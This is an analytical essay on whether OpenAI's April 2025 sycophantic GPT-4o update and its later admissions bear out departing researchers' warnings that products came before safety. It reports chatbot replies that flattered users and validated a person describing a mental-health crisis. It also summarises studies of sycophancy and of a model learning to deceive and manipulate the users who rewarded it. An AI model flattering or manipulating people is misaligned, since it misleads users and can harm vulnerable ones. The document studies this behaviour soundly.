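# Chatbot harm lawsuits and OpenAI's sycophancy admissions as evidence that products came before safety

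## What did the departing researchers warn of, and what would test it?

OpenAI is a San Francisco company that develops artificial intelligence. It started in late 2015 as a non-profit and later added a for-profit arm to raise money for very large computers. In autumn 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, in which the non-profit holds a 26 percent stake, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’*. Its best-known product is the chatbot ChatGPT, which it released to the public in November 2022. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text. GPT-4o later powered ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated the model several times.

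In the week of that launch, the two heads of OpenAI's long-term safety team left, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products. Other researchers who left that year made similar complaints that launches took priority over safety work. People now often cite two later bodies of evidence as proof of this products-before-safety warning. The first is OpenAI's explanation of why it released and then withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update tended to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of truth or of their interests. The second is a set of lawsuits over deaths and mental-health crises that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. Whether any of this is proof depends on what the researchers said, and much of that was not about chatbots.

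### The departures of 2024

William Saunders was the first to leave, resigning on 15 February 2024, according to a forum post Saunders made as William_S. Saunders had worked at OpenAI since 2021 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and later managed a team of four that studied the inner workings of language models. When a reader asked about the reasons for leaving and for posting, Saunders replied, "No comment."

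Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance, quit in April. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes the reason he gave on the forum LessWrong: "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI." OpenAI's stated aim is to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

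Ilya Sutskever and Leike both announced their exits on Tuesday 14 May, the day after the GPT-4o launch. They had jointly led Superalignment, a team OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how people could keep control of AI far more capable than themselves. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, fairly counted Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, among four prominent safety-minded people who had just left. Sutskever may have had concerns in private, but the public record contains no warning from him to test. *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that his farewell statement praised the company's leaders and expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". He had voted in November 2023 to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Sutskever played no part in directing the team after that, according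 to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024).

Praise and silence from people who left OpenAI in those months are hard to interpret because, according to Kahn, exit agreements forbade leavers to criticise the company and allowed it to take back shares they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was correcting the paperwork. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *OpenAI* that Kokotajlo gave up equity that made up 85 percent of his family's net worth rather than sign. That is a good reason to think Kokotajlo was sincere, though he could still have been wrong about OpenAI.

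Leike first announced only "I resigned", then explained why on Friday 17 May in a thread on X that thezvi reprinted in full. Leike described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, which had reached a breaking point, and wrote that in recent years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Headlines quoted that sentence, but a list a few lines above it shows more of what Leike had in mind. To prepare for "the next generations of models", Leike wanted the company to put much more of its effort into security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (how well a model holds up when people try to make it misbehave), alignment, confidentiality and societal impact. Monitoring, safety and societal impact could stretch to cover a chatbot that flatters its users, but the rest mostly concerns systems that did not yet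 exist. Leike did not name any release that leaders had pushed through against advice, or anyone whom a product had hurt.

Saunders began to speak publicly that summer. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* recounts an interview with the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz in which Saunders recalled wondering whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic, and accused it of "prioritizing getting out newer, shinier products". Saunders was more specific in a Washington Post article, reprinted by the Sun Journal, which also reported that testers squeezed GPT-4o's safety evaluations into one week. There Saunders described safety work that was repeatedly "rushed and not very solid" so that a new product could ship on time. Of everything the four said in 2024, this comes closest to a claim about ordinary launches. Insofar as it rests on what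 Saunders saw, it covers only launches before GPT-4o, because Saunders left three months before that model's release.

On 17 September 2024 Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He was discussing tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, rather than everything the company ships. He credited OpenAI with pioneering parts of that testing but warned that the company might miss such capabilities "in future AI systems".

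Fortune (2024) listed eight further departures by late August, including the cofounder John Schulman. Few gave public reasons as pointed as Leike's. Kokotajlo continued to speak out, co-signing a letter to California's governor. In the letter, quoted by The Decoder, the signatories say they resigned because they "lost trust" that OpenAI would develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly.

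### What Altman and Brockman answered

Altman first replied to Leike, "he's right we have a lot more to do," and promised a longer post. OpenAI's president, Brockman, published that post, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, under both men's names. They said that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and called for international governance early, that it had been laying the foundations for safe release, and that future work would be harder than past work. As an example of those foundations, they cited GPT-4, saying that teams had done "a great deal of work" before its launch and had kept improving its behaviour with lessons from use. For the harder work ahead, they pointed to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for testing models for catastrophic risks such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks.

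thezvi found nothing new in the statement and thought it failed to address the concerns. That is nearly right. Brockman and Altman did not deny that safety had taken a back seat, and they did not mention computing power, which Leike had complained about by name. Nor did they concede the point: agreeing that there is more to do is not agreeing that launches came first. But they did write one thing that an outsider can check against later conduct. They said they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines."

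### The dispute over computing power

Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", the processing power that researchers need to train and study models. When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

Kahn spoke to half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. They said that the team never received anything close to 20 percent, and that leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. They said that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. Most of the sources said that the shortage grew worse after the failed removal of Altman in November 2023, but one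 said that it had been a problem from the start. The timing bears on whether the shortage was a punishment of Sutskever's faction.

It is also unclear what OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI has until the summer of 2027 to meet the commitment.

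In a letter that Senator Schatz's office published, senators asked what OpenAI was doing to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research, and what the true percentage was if it wasn't doing so. OpenAI replied that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated this on 1 August 2024 in a post that NDTV reproduced, writing of "safety efforts across the entire company". The 2023 announcement fits neither side's version well, because it covered more than Leike's team but much less than everything OpenAI calls safety. It dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team the chief bet, and said that many teams would contribute.

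The refused requests matter more than the percentage. If Kahn's sources are right, a team that OpenAI had presented as vital could not get chips that went to other work. That is evidence about priorities within a research budget, but not about whether anyone launched a product too soon.

### Three claims inside one warning

"Products came before safety" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

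| Claim | What it asserts | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure claim | Commercial deadlines and goals pressed on safety work | Staff accounts of shortened tests or refused resources; an acknowledgement by the company | Launch dates that moved to fit the tests; safety teams that got the time and compute they asked for |
| Override claim | That pressure led leaders to release a product against a safety objection or without a needed safety step | A dated objection or a missing test, proof that the decision-makers knew of it, and a commercial reason for going ahead | Records showing that nobody objected and that the needed tests ran and raised no alarm; a launch that leaders held back on safety grounds |
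| Harm claim | A release decided in that way injured people | Proof of an override for a particular release, and evidence that the neglected fault caused particular injuries | Injuries that began before the release or would have happened without it; a skipped step that would not have caught the fault |

The harm claim can be true only if the override claim is true, and the override claim can be true only if the pressure claim is, so neither can be more probable than the pressure claim. Almost every company with a launch calendar puts some pressure on the people who test its products, so showing that OpenAI did too would not show much.

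In 2024, the researchers mainly made the pressure claim. Saunders's phrase "deployment over rigor" leans towards the override claim, but without an example. None of the four made the harm claim about a product already on sale.

The override claim is that a company set aside a known safety concern to launch a product. This is easy to confuse with a plain mistake, where a company runs every test it believes it needs, gets good results, and still ships something harmful. People hurt by the product would have every reason to be angry, but the cause would be bad science or bad judgement.

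### How much a piece of evidence is worth

The usual measure of how strongly evidence favours a claim is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who states a belief in the claim as odds can then update it by multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

When a company ships a faulty product, a later admission that it should have tested more is far weaker evidence that it put the launch first than an internal email overriding a safety objection, though the admission is far more likely to turn up. Some invented numbers show why. If a launch-first company would make the admission nine times in ten, and a careful company that had slipped up would make it six times in ten, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. A reader who began at even odds should then move to 3 to 2, a probability of 60 percent.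 But suppose a lawsuit turns up an email in which a safety lead objects to a launch and an executive replies that the date cannot move. If one launch-first company in five would leave such an email behind, and one careful company in a hundred, the ratio is 20, and even odds become 20 to 1, or about 95 percent.

Refused requests for compute are considerably more probable if the pressure claim is true than if it is false. The ratio of those probabilities is much closer to 1 for the override claim, since a company might deny a research team compute and still stop every launch that its testers objected to.

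Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, seeing one piece doesn't change how likely we are to see the other. Two independent items with a ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 9. If the second item only repeats the first, its ratio is 1 and the total stays at 3. Evidence can therefore confirm the warning only if it doesn't come from the warning itself. A lawsuit that quotes Leike's thread to show that OpenAI put products first adds no evidence beyond the thread, and neither does a news story that cites the lawsuit.

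The evidence in the compute dispute comes from fewer independent sources than it first appears to. It consists of Leike's thread, the accounts of Kahn's six sources, a similar account that a team member gave TechCrunch, as thezvi notes, and Saunders's testimony that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". All of these people worked on the same team or knew its work closely, the team had only about 25 members left when OpenAI dissolved it, and some of the anonymous sources may be the same people. Together, their accounts make it quite likely that OpenAI's leaders refused the team's requests for compute, but they are much weaker evidence of why. A team that is refused chips will tend to believe that other teams got them for bad reasons, and sometimes it will be right. An admission by OpenAI would be stronger evidence of the reasons,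 because the company has a strong incentive not to make one.

Leike published his warning in May 2024, eleven months before the April 2025 update, so the update cannot have influenced it. But lawyers who drafted complaints after May 2024 had access to the warning and could write their case to match it.

### Is a flattering chatbot a fair test?

OpenAI's handling of the flattering version of ChatGPT would not obviously vindicate people whose main worry was AGI, even if it was as bad as the company's harshest critics believe.

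The risks are of different kinds. According to the Sun Journal article, OpenAI's preparedness work concerned catastrophes that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars or kill or severely harm many people. A test for help with bioweapons would not detect flattery, however long the testers had to run it. Different teams also handled different risks. OpenAI had a long-standing division for concrete harms such as bias and misinformation, separate from Superalignment and the newer preparedness team. Outsiders at the time also saw the departures as a dispute about the most extreme risks. A commentary in Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. The commentator Colin Fraser, a sceptic quoted by thezvi, argued that OpenAI invests in preventing abuse of its products and harmful output, but cannot afford basic research into "ill-defined science fiction scenarios".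 If Fraser is right, OpenAI could neglect Superalignment while still taking care over ChatGPT, and a failure in ChatGPT would be evidence of some other problem.

But the same leaders are responsible for both kinds of release, choosing the dates and deciding how to handle objections. Leike complained of "culture and processes", and a company that puts launch dates ahead of safety is unlikely to do so only for models that might help build weapons. The researchers also warned of risks other than extinction. The open letter that Saunders signed with other current and former employees, and attached to the Senate testimony, lists manipulation and misinformation alongside entrenched inequality and the loss of control over AI.

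The better argument is that the chatbot failures also have a technical link to the researchers' warnings. Saunders told the senators that human supervisors train today's systems by rewarding them when they "appear to be doing the right thing", and warned of later systems that would find new ways to manipulate those supervisors. A chatbot that learns to please people when it should be helping them is a mild, early case of the same fault. If a company misses the mild case, there is some reason to doubt that it would catch a severe one. Brockman and Altman cited lessons from deployment as part of their case that OpenAI could be trusted, so they have little ground to object when others draw lessons from a deployment that went wrong.

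ChatGPT is a fair test of what the researchers said about how OpenAI decides to ship, but a poor test of most of their other claims. It can make the pressure and override claims more or less probable, but it can't settle whether Superalignment deserved more compute or whether OpenAI's security was as weak as Saunders told the Senate. Nobody can yet check Kokotajlo's forecast about how the company will behave around the arrival of AGI. Even for decisions to ship, how OpenAI handles small risks is only a loose guide to how it would handle large ones. Managers who approve a change to a chatbot's personality with little scrutiny might still stop a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and those who take great care over the chatbot because it is a billion-dollar product might take less care over a danger that no customer has complained about.

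## Why did the April 2025 GPT-4o update flatter users, and why was it released?

OpenAI trained the April 2025 update partly on what users liked, and users often like agreement. It released the model because its tests looked good and trial users approved, even though some of its testers thought something was off. OpenAI has admitted all of this. The remaining dispute is about how clearly those testers had identified the problem before the launch.

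### Six days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts. Altman promised improvements in "both intelligence and personality", Del Valle reported in *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman*. That Friday, a user on X complained that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here’s why* (2025). The user's "lately" suggests that the problem began before that week's update.

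Over the weekend, users filled X and Reddit with screenshots. In one, which Nolan (2025) described in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and ChatGPT answered, "That's incredibly powerful." When a Reddit user pitched a joke business selling excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and, by the user's account, recommended investing $30,000 in it. The software developer Simon Willison quoted that reply at length in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and called it a favourite example. Another user said they had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT apparently reassured them, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025).

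The technology site VentureBeat (2025) reproduced a less funny reply, which an account critical of AI had posted. The prompt was written in the voice of an imaginary person who had stopped taking medication and left home, believing that relatives were sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT's reply included "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Someone else asked about their IQ in deliberately misspelled English, and ChatGPT put it between 130 and 145.

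People wrote several of these prompts to provoke bad replies, and they shared the worst ones. The screenshots show that the update could produce such replies, but not how often it did. Altman nonetheless acknowledged the general problem on Sunday 27 April, when he wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he added that parts of them were very good.

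Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that it places ahead of every conversation. Willison (2025) compared the two versions. In the old one, OpenAI told the model, "Try to match the user’s vibe", and in the new one it told the model to avoid "sycophantic flattery". On Monday Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now found an antidote. But the problem came from the model's training. OpenAI later said that the "vibe" phrase had not caused it and that the new prompt was a stopgap, as Willison (2025) noted in an update.

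OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o on Monday 28 April, and the rollback took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, Altman announced that all free users had the older version back and that paying users would follow. OpenAI published its first explanation the same day.

### How OpenAI trains an update

Between GPT-4o's launch and the end of April 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to the version in ChatGPT, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI's engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined the promising ones in a single new model.

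OpenAI starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones and less likely to give answers like the low-scoring ones.

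The score combines several reward signals. According to OpenAI, some of these assess whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, and the choice of signals and weights shapes how the trained model behaves.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Neither of its posts gives how the reward signals were weighted or the result of retraining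 the model with one change left out, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### A toy example

Some invented numbers show how a signal can lose its hold without anyone switching it off. Suppose that a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan and the model can reply candidly or with flattery. The main signal scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9, because people enjoy praise. The total is

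total reward = main + w × thumbs

where w is the weight on the thumbs signal.

| w | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Which wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.77 | Candid |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.04 | Tie |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.40 | Flattering |

The candid reply starts 0.3 ahead, and each unit of w adds 0.5 more to the flattering reply's score than to the candid reply's. The flattering reply therefore scores higher once w exceeds 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. The candid reply still leads by 0.3 on the main signal, but that signal is now a smaller part of the total.

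In the same example, two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. If OpenAI sets w at 0.4, the candid reply still scores higher than the flattering one, by 0.96 to 0.86. If another change makes the main signal a little worse at detecting flattery, so that it scores the flattering reply 0.65 instead of 0.5, the candid reply still scores higher in a test without the thumbs signal, by 0.80 to 0.65. With both changes in place, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.01 to 0.96, and engineers who checked each change separately would have missed the problem.

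How far the model moves also depends on how hard the training pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a scoring system learns from people's preferences and the model then learns to score well. When there are only two possible replies, their result comes down to

odds of flattery after = odds before × e^(β × (reward for flattery − reward for candour))

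where β measures how strongly the training favours reward over staying close to the original model. Say that the original model flatters one time in five. With w at 1, the flattering reply is 0.2 ahead, and a β of 10 raises the rate to about 65 percent. With w at 0.3 it is 0.15 behind, and exactly the same amount of training cuts the rate to about 5 percent. Reinforcement learning can cure flattery or breed it, depending on which side of the threshold the weights fall.

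### Does approval really reward flattery?

The toy example assumes that people rate flattery higher. Researchers had evidence of this well before April 2025, though it was more mixed than suggested by the usual summary that human feedback makes chatbots sycophantic.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user answered a reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies that people had already compared for helpfulness. The labels covered 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. The researchers then fitted a statistical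 model to predict from these labels which reply people had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that people preferred a reply by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model behind Claude 2 (a program that learns from past comparisons to score new replies) on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the truthful reply usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Optimizing replies for such a model's scores had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning,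 but picking the best-scoring of up to 32 sampled replies reduced two of the three kinds that the researchers measured. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began.

Those ratings came mostly from paid workers. Training on ratings from ordinary users raises a further problem, because the model can learn which users reward harmful replies and treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. The trained model learned to encourage drug use in therapy-like conversations and to lie that a booking had gone through. When only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and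 behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard sycophancy tests often detected no change. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they concede that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. Their results show what this kind of training can produce if a few people reward bad advice, but not that ChatGPT's users do so or that OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback had this effect.

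*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, is much closer to a live version of the toy example. The researchers built a reward signal from users' heart reactions to replies from Meta's chatbot. They trained three versions of the model with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on that signal, kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. Heart reactions rose by 9.7 percent at the lower weight and 28 percent at the higher one, from a base of about one message in a thousand. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 percent, and safety scores also fell. The model became more cheerful. Because people tend to leave a heart when a chat ends warmly, the version with the highest weight also started saying goodbye in the middle of conversations. The study measured tone, not sycophancy,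 but it shows that putting more weight on user approval increased approval at the expense of helpfulness and safety.

In the newest work, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, agreeing replies scored higher on average. Selecting more strongly for high scores made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the formula predicts. They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to mark down the correction. They have not tested this, but a thumbs-up button does collect ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

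Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, also from Meta, are more sceptical about blaming human preferences. In three large collections of human comparisons, the replies people preferred were only slightly more agreeable than the ones they rejected, and mostly where agreement was appropriate. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was larger in Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote on replies to their own questions, when a user made a false claim about a moral or personal matter. There it was 23.4 points, while for such claims in a collection from paid annotators in five countries it was slightly negative. This fits the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own prompts, though the collections also differ in other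 ways.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other causes of sycophancy. When they trained a small model with an AI judge that scored replies for qualities such as supportiveness or social harmony, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judge favoured the opposite qualities. A short profile of the user, placed just before the question, had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7 points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. OpenAI had written in May 2025 that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The profiles were synthetic, so the experiment can't establish what happened that April, but memory now seems a more likely contributor than it did then.

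All this makes OpenAI's explanation credible. It also suggests that asking people what they like doesn't inevitably produce flattery. Much depends on who does the rating and how much weight the developer gives their ratings, and OpenAI controlled that weight.

### What the tests caught and missed

OpenAI checks a candidate model in several ways before release. Offline evaluations test it on fixed sets of questions in areas such as maths, coding and chat. In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to it at length and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec asks. Safety evaluations can block a launch, but at the time they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also runs its Preparedness Framework tests on potentially frontier models and has people attack them to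 look for weaknesses. The last check is an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company must have thought the issue mattered, because its Model Spec already said that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", as Nolan pointed out. The update flattered people so openly that a fairly crude test would probably have caught it.

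The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. The only warning OpenAI acknowledges came from the spot checks, where some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says it launched the update anyway "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI should have trusted the A/B result much less than it did. It had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, and its A/B tests also count those ratings. A model that had learned to flatter and one that had become more useful would both do well on that measure, so the good result was little help in telling which OpenAI had built. The testers' unease was vague, but it was the only evidence that did not come from user approval or from tests designed to look for something else. Han and colleagues recommend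 using predicted heart reactions to screen new models only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the signal mainly captures a positive tone.

An A/B test can also miss how people react to constant flattery. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, guessed that people prefer flattering answers when comparing two replies but come to hate flattery once it is everywhere. Piper compared the episode to New Coke, the reformulated drink. The entrepreneur Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's chief executive for about three days in November 2023, called sycophancy "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests", according to VentureBeat. "Inevitable" is too strong, since a company can overrule A/B results. OpenAI followed them even though its testers had given it a reason not to.

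### What OpenAI left out at first

OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It described the resulting responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous". It did not mention the testers' doubts, the A/B test or the lack of a sycophancy evaluation, so readers would not have known that OpenAI had faced a choice about releasing the update. Willison called the post "relatively thin".

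Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, took questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback and acknowledged that it had been a mistake to give too much weight to signals such as thumbs-up, according to a second VentureBeat article (2025). Her explanation described an error in training. OpenAI did not disclose until 2 May that people inside the company had sensed a problem before the launch and that it had released the update anyway.

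The two posts also describe the thumbs ratings differently. The first describes them as a routine part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while in the second, the April update added the reward signal based on them. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that the company had apparently not trained on them like this earlier, despite having collected them for a couple of years.

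OpenAI also changed its description of the harm. On 29 April it wrote that sycophantic conversations could be uncomfortable, unsettling and distressing. Three days later it wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It promised to let behaviour problems block future launches, even when the metrics looked good.

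### What the New York Times found

For a November 2025 New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and A/B tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. The winner was a version staff called HH. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

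OpenAI's posts do not mention the rate at which users return each day. The second post lists "usage patterns" as one thing that A/B tests measure, without specifying which patterns counted in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the daily or weekly return rate had by then become an important measure at OpenAI, and that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told them that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is a fair reason to track the rate, but people also return to something that flatters them, so the return rate, like thumbs-up ratings, could not distinguish a useful model from a sycophantic one.

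The Times also reported that the version OpenAI restored was one from late March called GG. Both of OpenAI's posts describe the restored model as more balanced, and it presumably was more balanced than HH. But Altman had just called "the last couple of" updates sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back any further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

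The most important difference between the Times's account and OpenAI's is over what testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn’t explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had thought HH felt off. The reporters describe HH as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

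The two accounts may be compatible. OpenAI admits that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the team could have used the channel for that wider discussion without using the word in its test report on HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the channel before the release decision in their story but don't say when it was created. The employees were also speaking months later, after the problem was known, and people tend to remember their doubts as clearer than they were. OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing the warning as vague. If the team did tell the people who approved the launch that HH was sycophantic, then OpenAI released it despite a specific warning rather than a vague one, and its account of 2 May is misleading on the most important point. The dated messages in the Slack channel would probably show whether the team gave that warning.

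## Do OpenAI's admissions show product pressure overriding safety?

OpenAI's admissions show that it gave users' approval more weight than its own testers' doubts when it released the April 2025 update. They do not show that anyone in the company had recognised those doubts as a safety problem. The admissions therefore support the claim that OpenAI was under product pressure fairly well, but only partly support the claim that this pressure overrode safety. They do not support the claim that users were harmed, because OpenAI wrote on 2 May 2025 that sycophantic behaviour "can raise safety concerns", but not that it had injured anyone.

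### How far to believe the company

A statement against the speaker's own interest is usually more credible than a flattering one, because people seldom invent things that make them look bad. By that standard, OpenAI's most valuable admission is that some testers had thought the model slightly off, which it had left out of its first post. OpenAI may have disclosed this to win back trust, or because it feared an employee would leak it, but either motive would give it little reason to make the fact up.

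OpenAI's account of its own motives deserves less trust. It said it released the model because people in the trial liked it. That is probably true, but a company explaining a bad launch will tend to pick the most innocent motive that fits the facts, and outsiders can't check whether there were others. Several people may have taken part in the decision for different reasons, but OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch the model" and named nobody.

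### What each admission supports

OpenAI admitted that staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet no release test measured it. This supports one part of the claim that product pressure overrode safety, namely that a safety step was missing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher had identified the danger of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. In an opinion article for the New York Times that appears in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler later wrote that such a test would cost less than $10 in computing power.

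The test's low price makes the omission harder to excuse, but it also makes deadline pressure a weaker explanation. A company in a hurry gains most by skipping tests that take weeks. Skipping one this cheap looks more like inattention, or the ordinary lag between research and release checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests. However, the main drawback of a test for a company in a hurry may be that a bad result would oblige it to delay the launch.

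OpenAI's second admission is that problems with a model's behaviour did not count as reasons to block a launch. OpenAI tested for hallucination (a model making things up) and deception, but used the results mostly to track progress. It called its review of general behaviour "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it already tracked. This gives some support to the claim that product pressure overrode safety, because a company that wanted to protect its launch dates would limit the kinds of problems that could stop a launch.

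But another explanation, awkward for the researchers who left, is that even a company that fully shared their focus on catastrophic risks might have had nothing in place to stop a sycophantic model.

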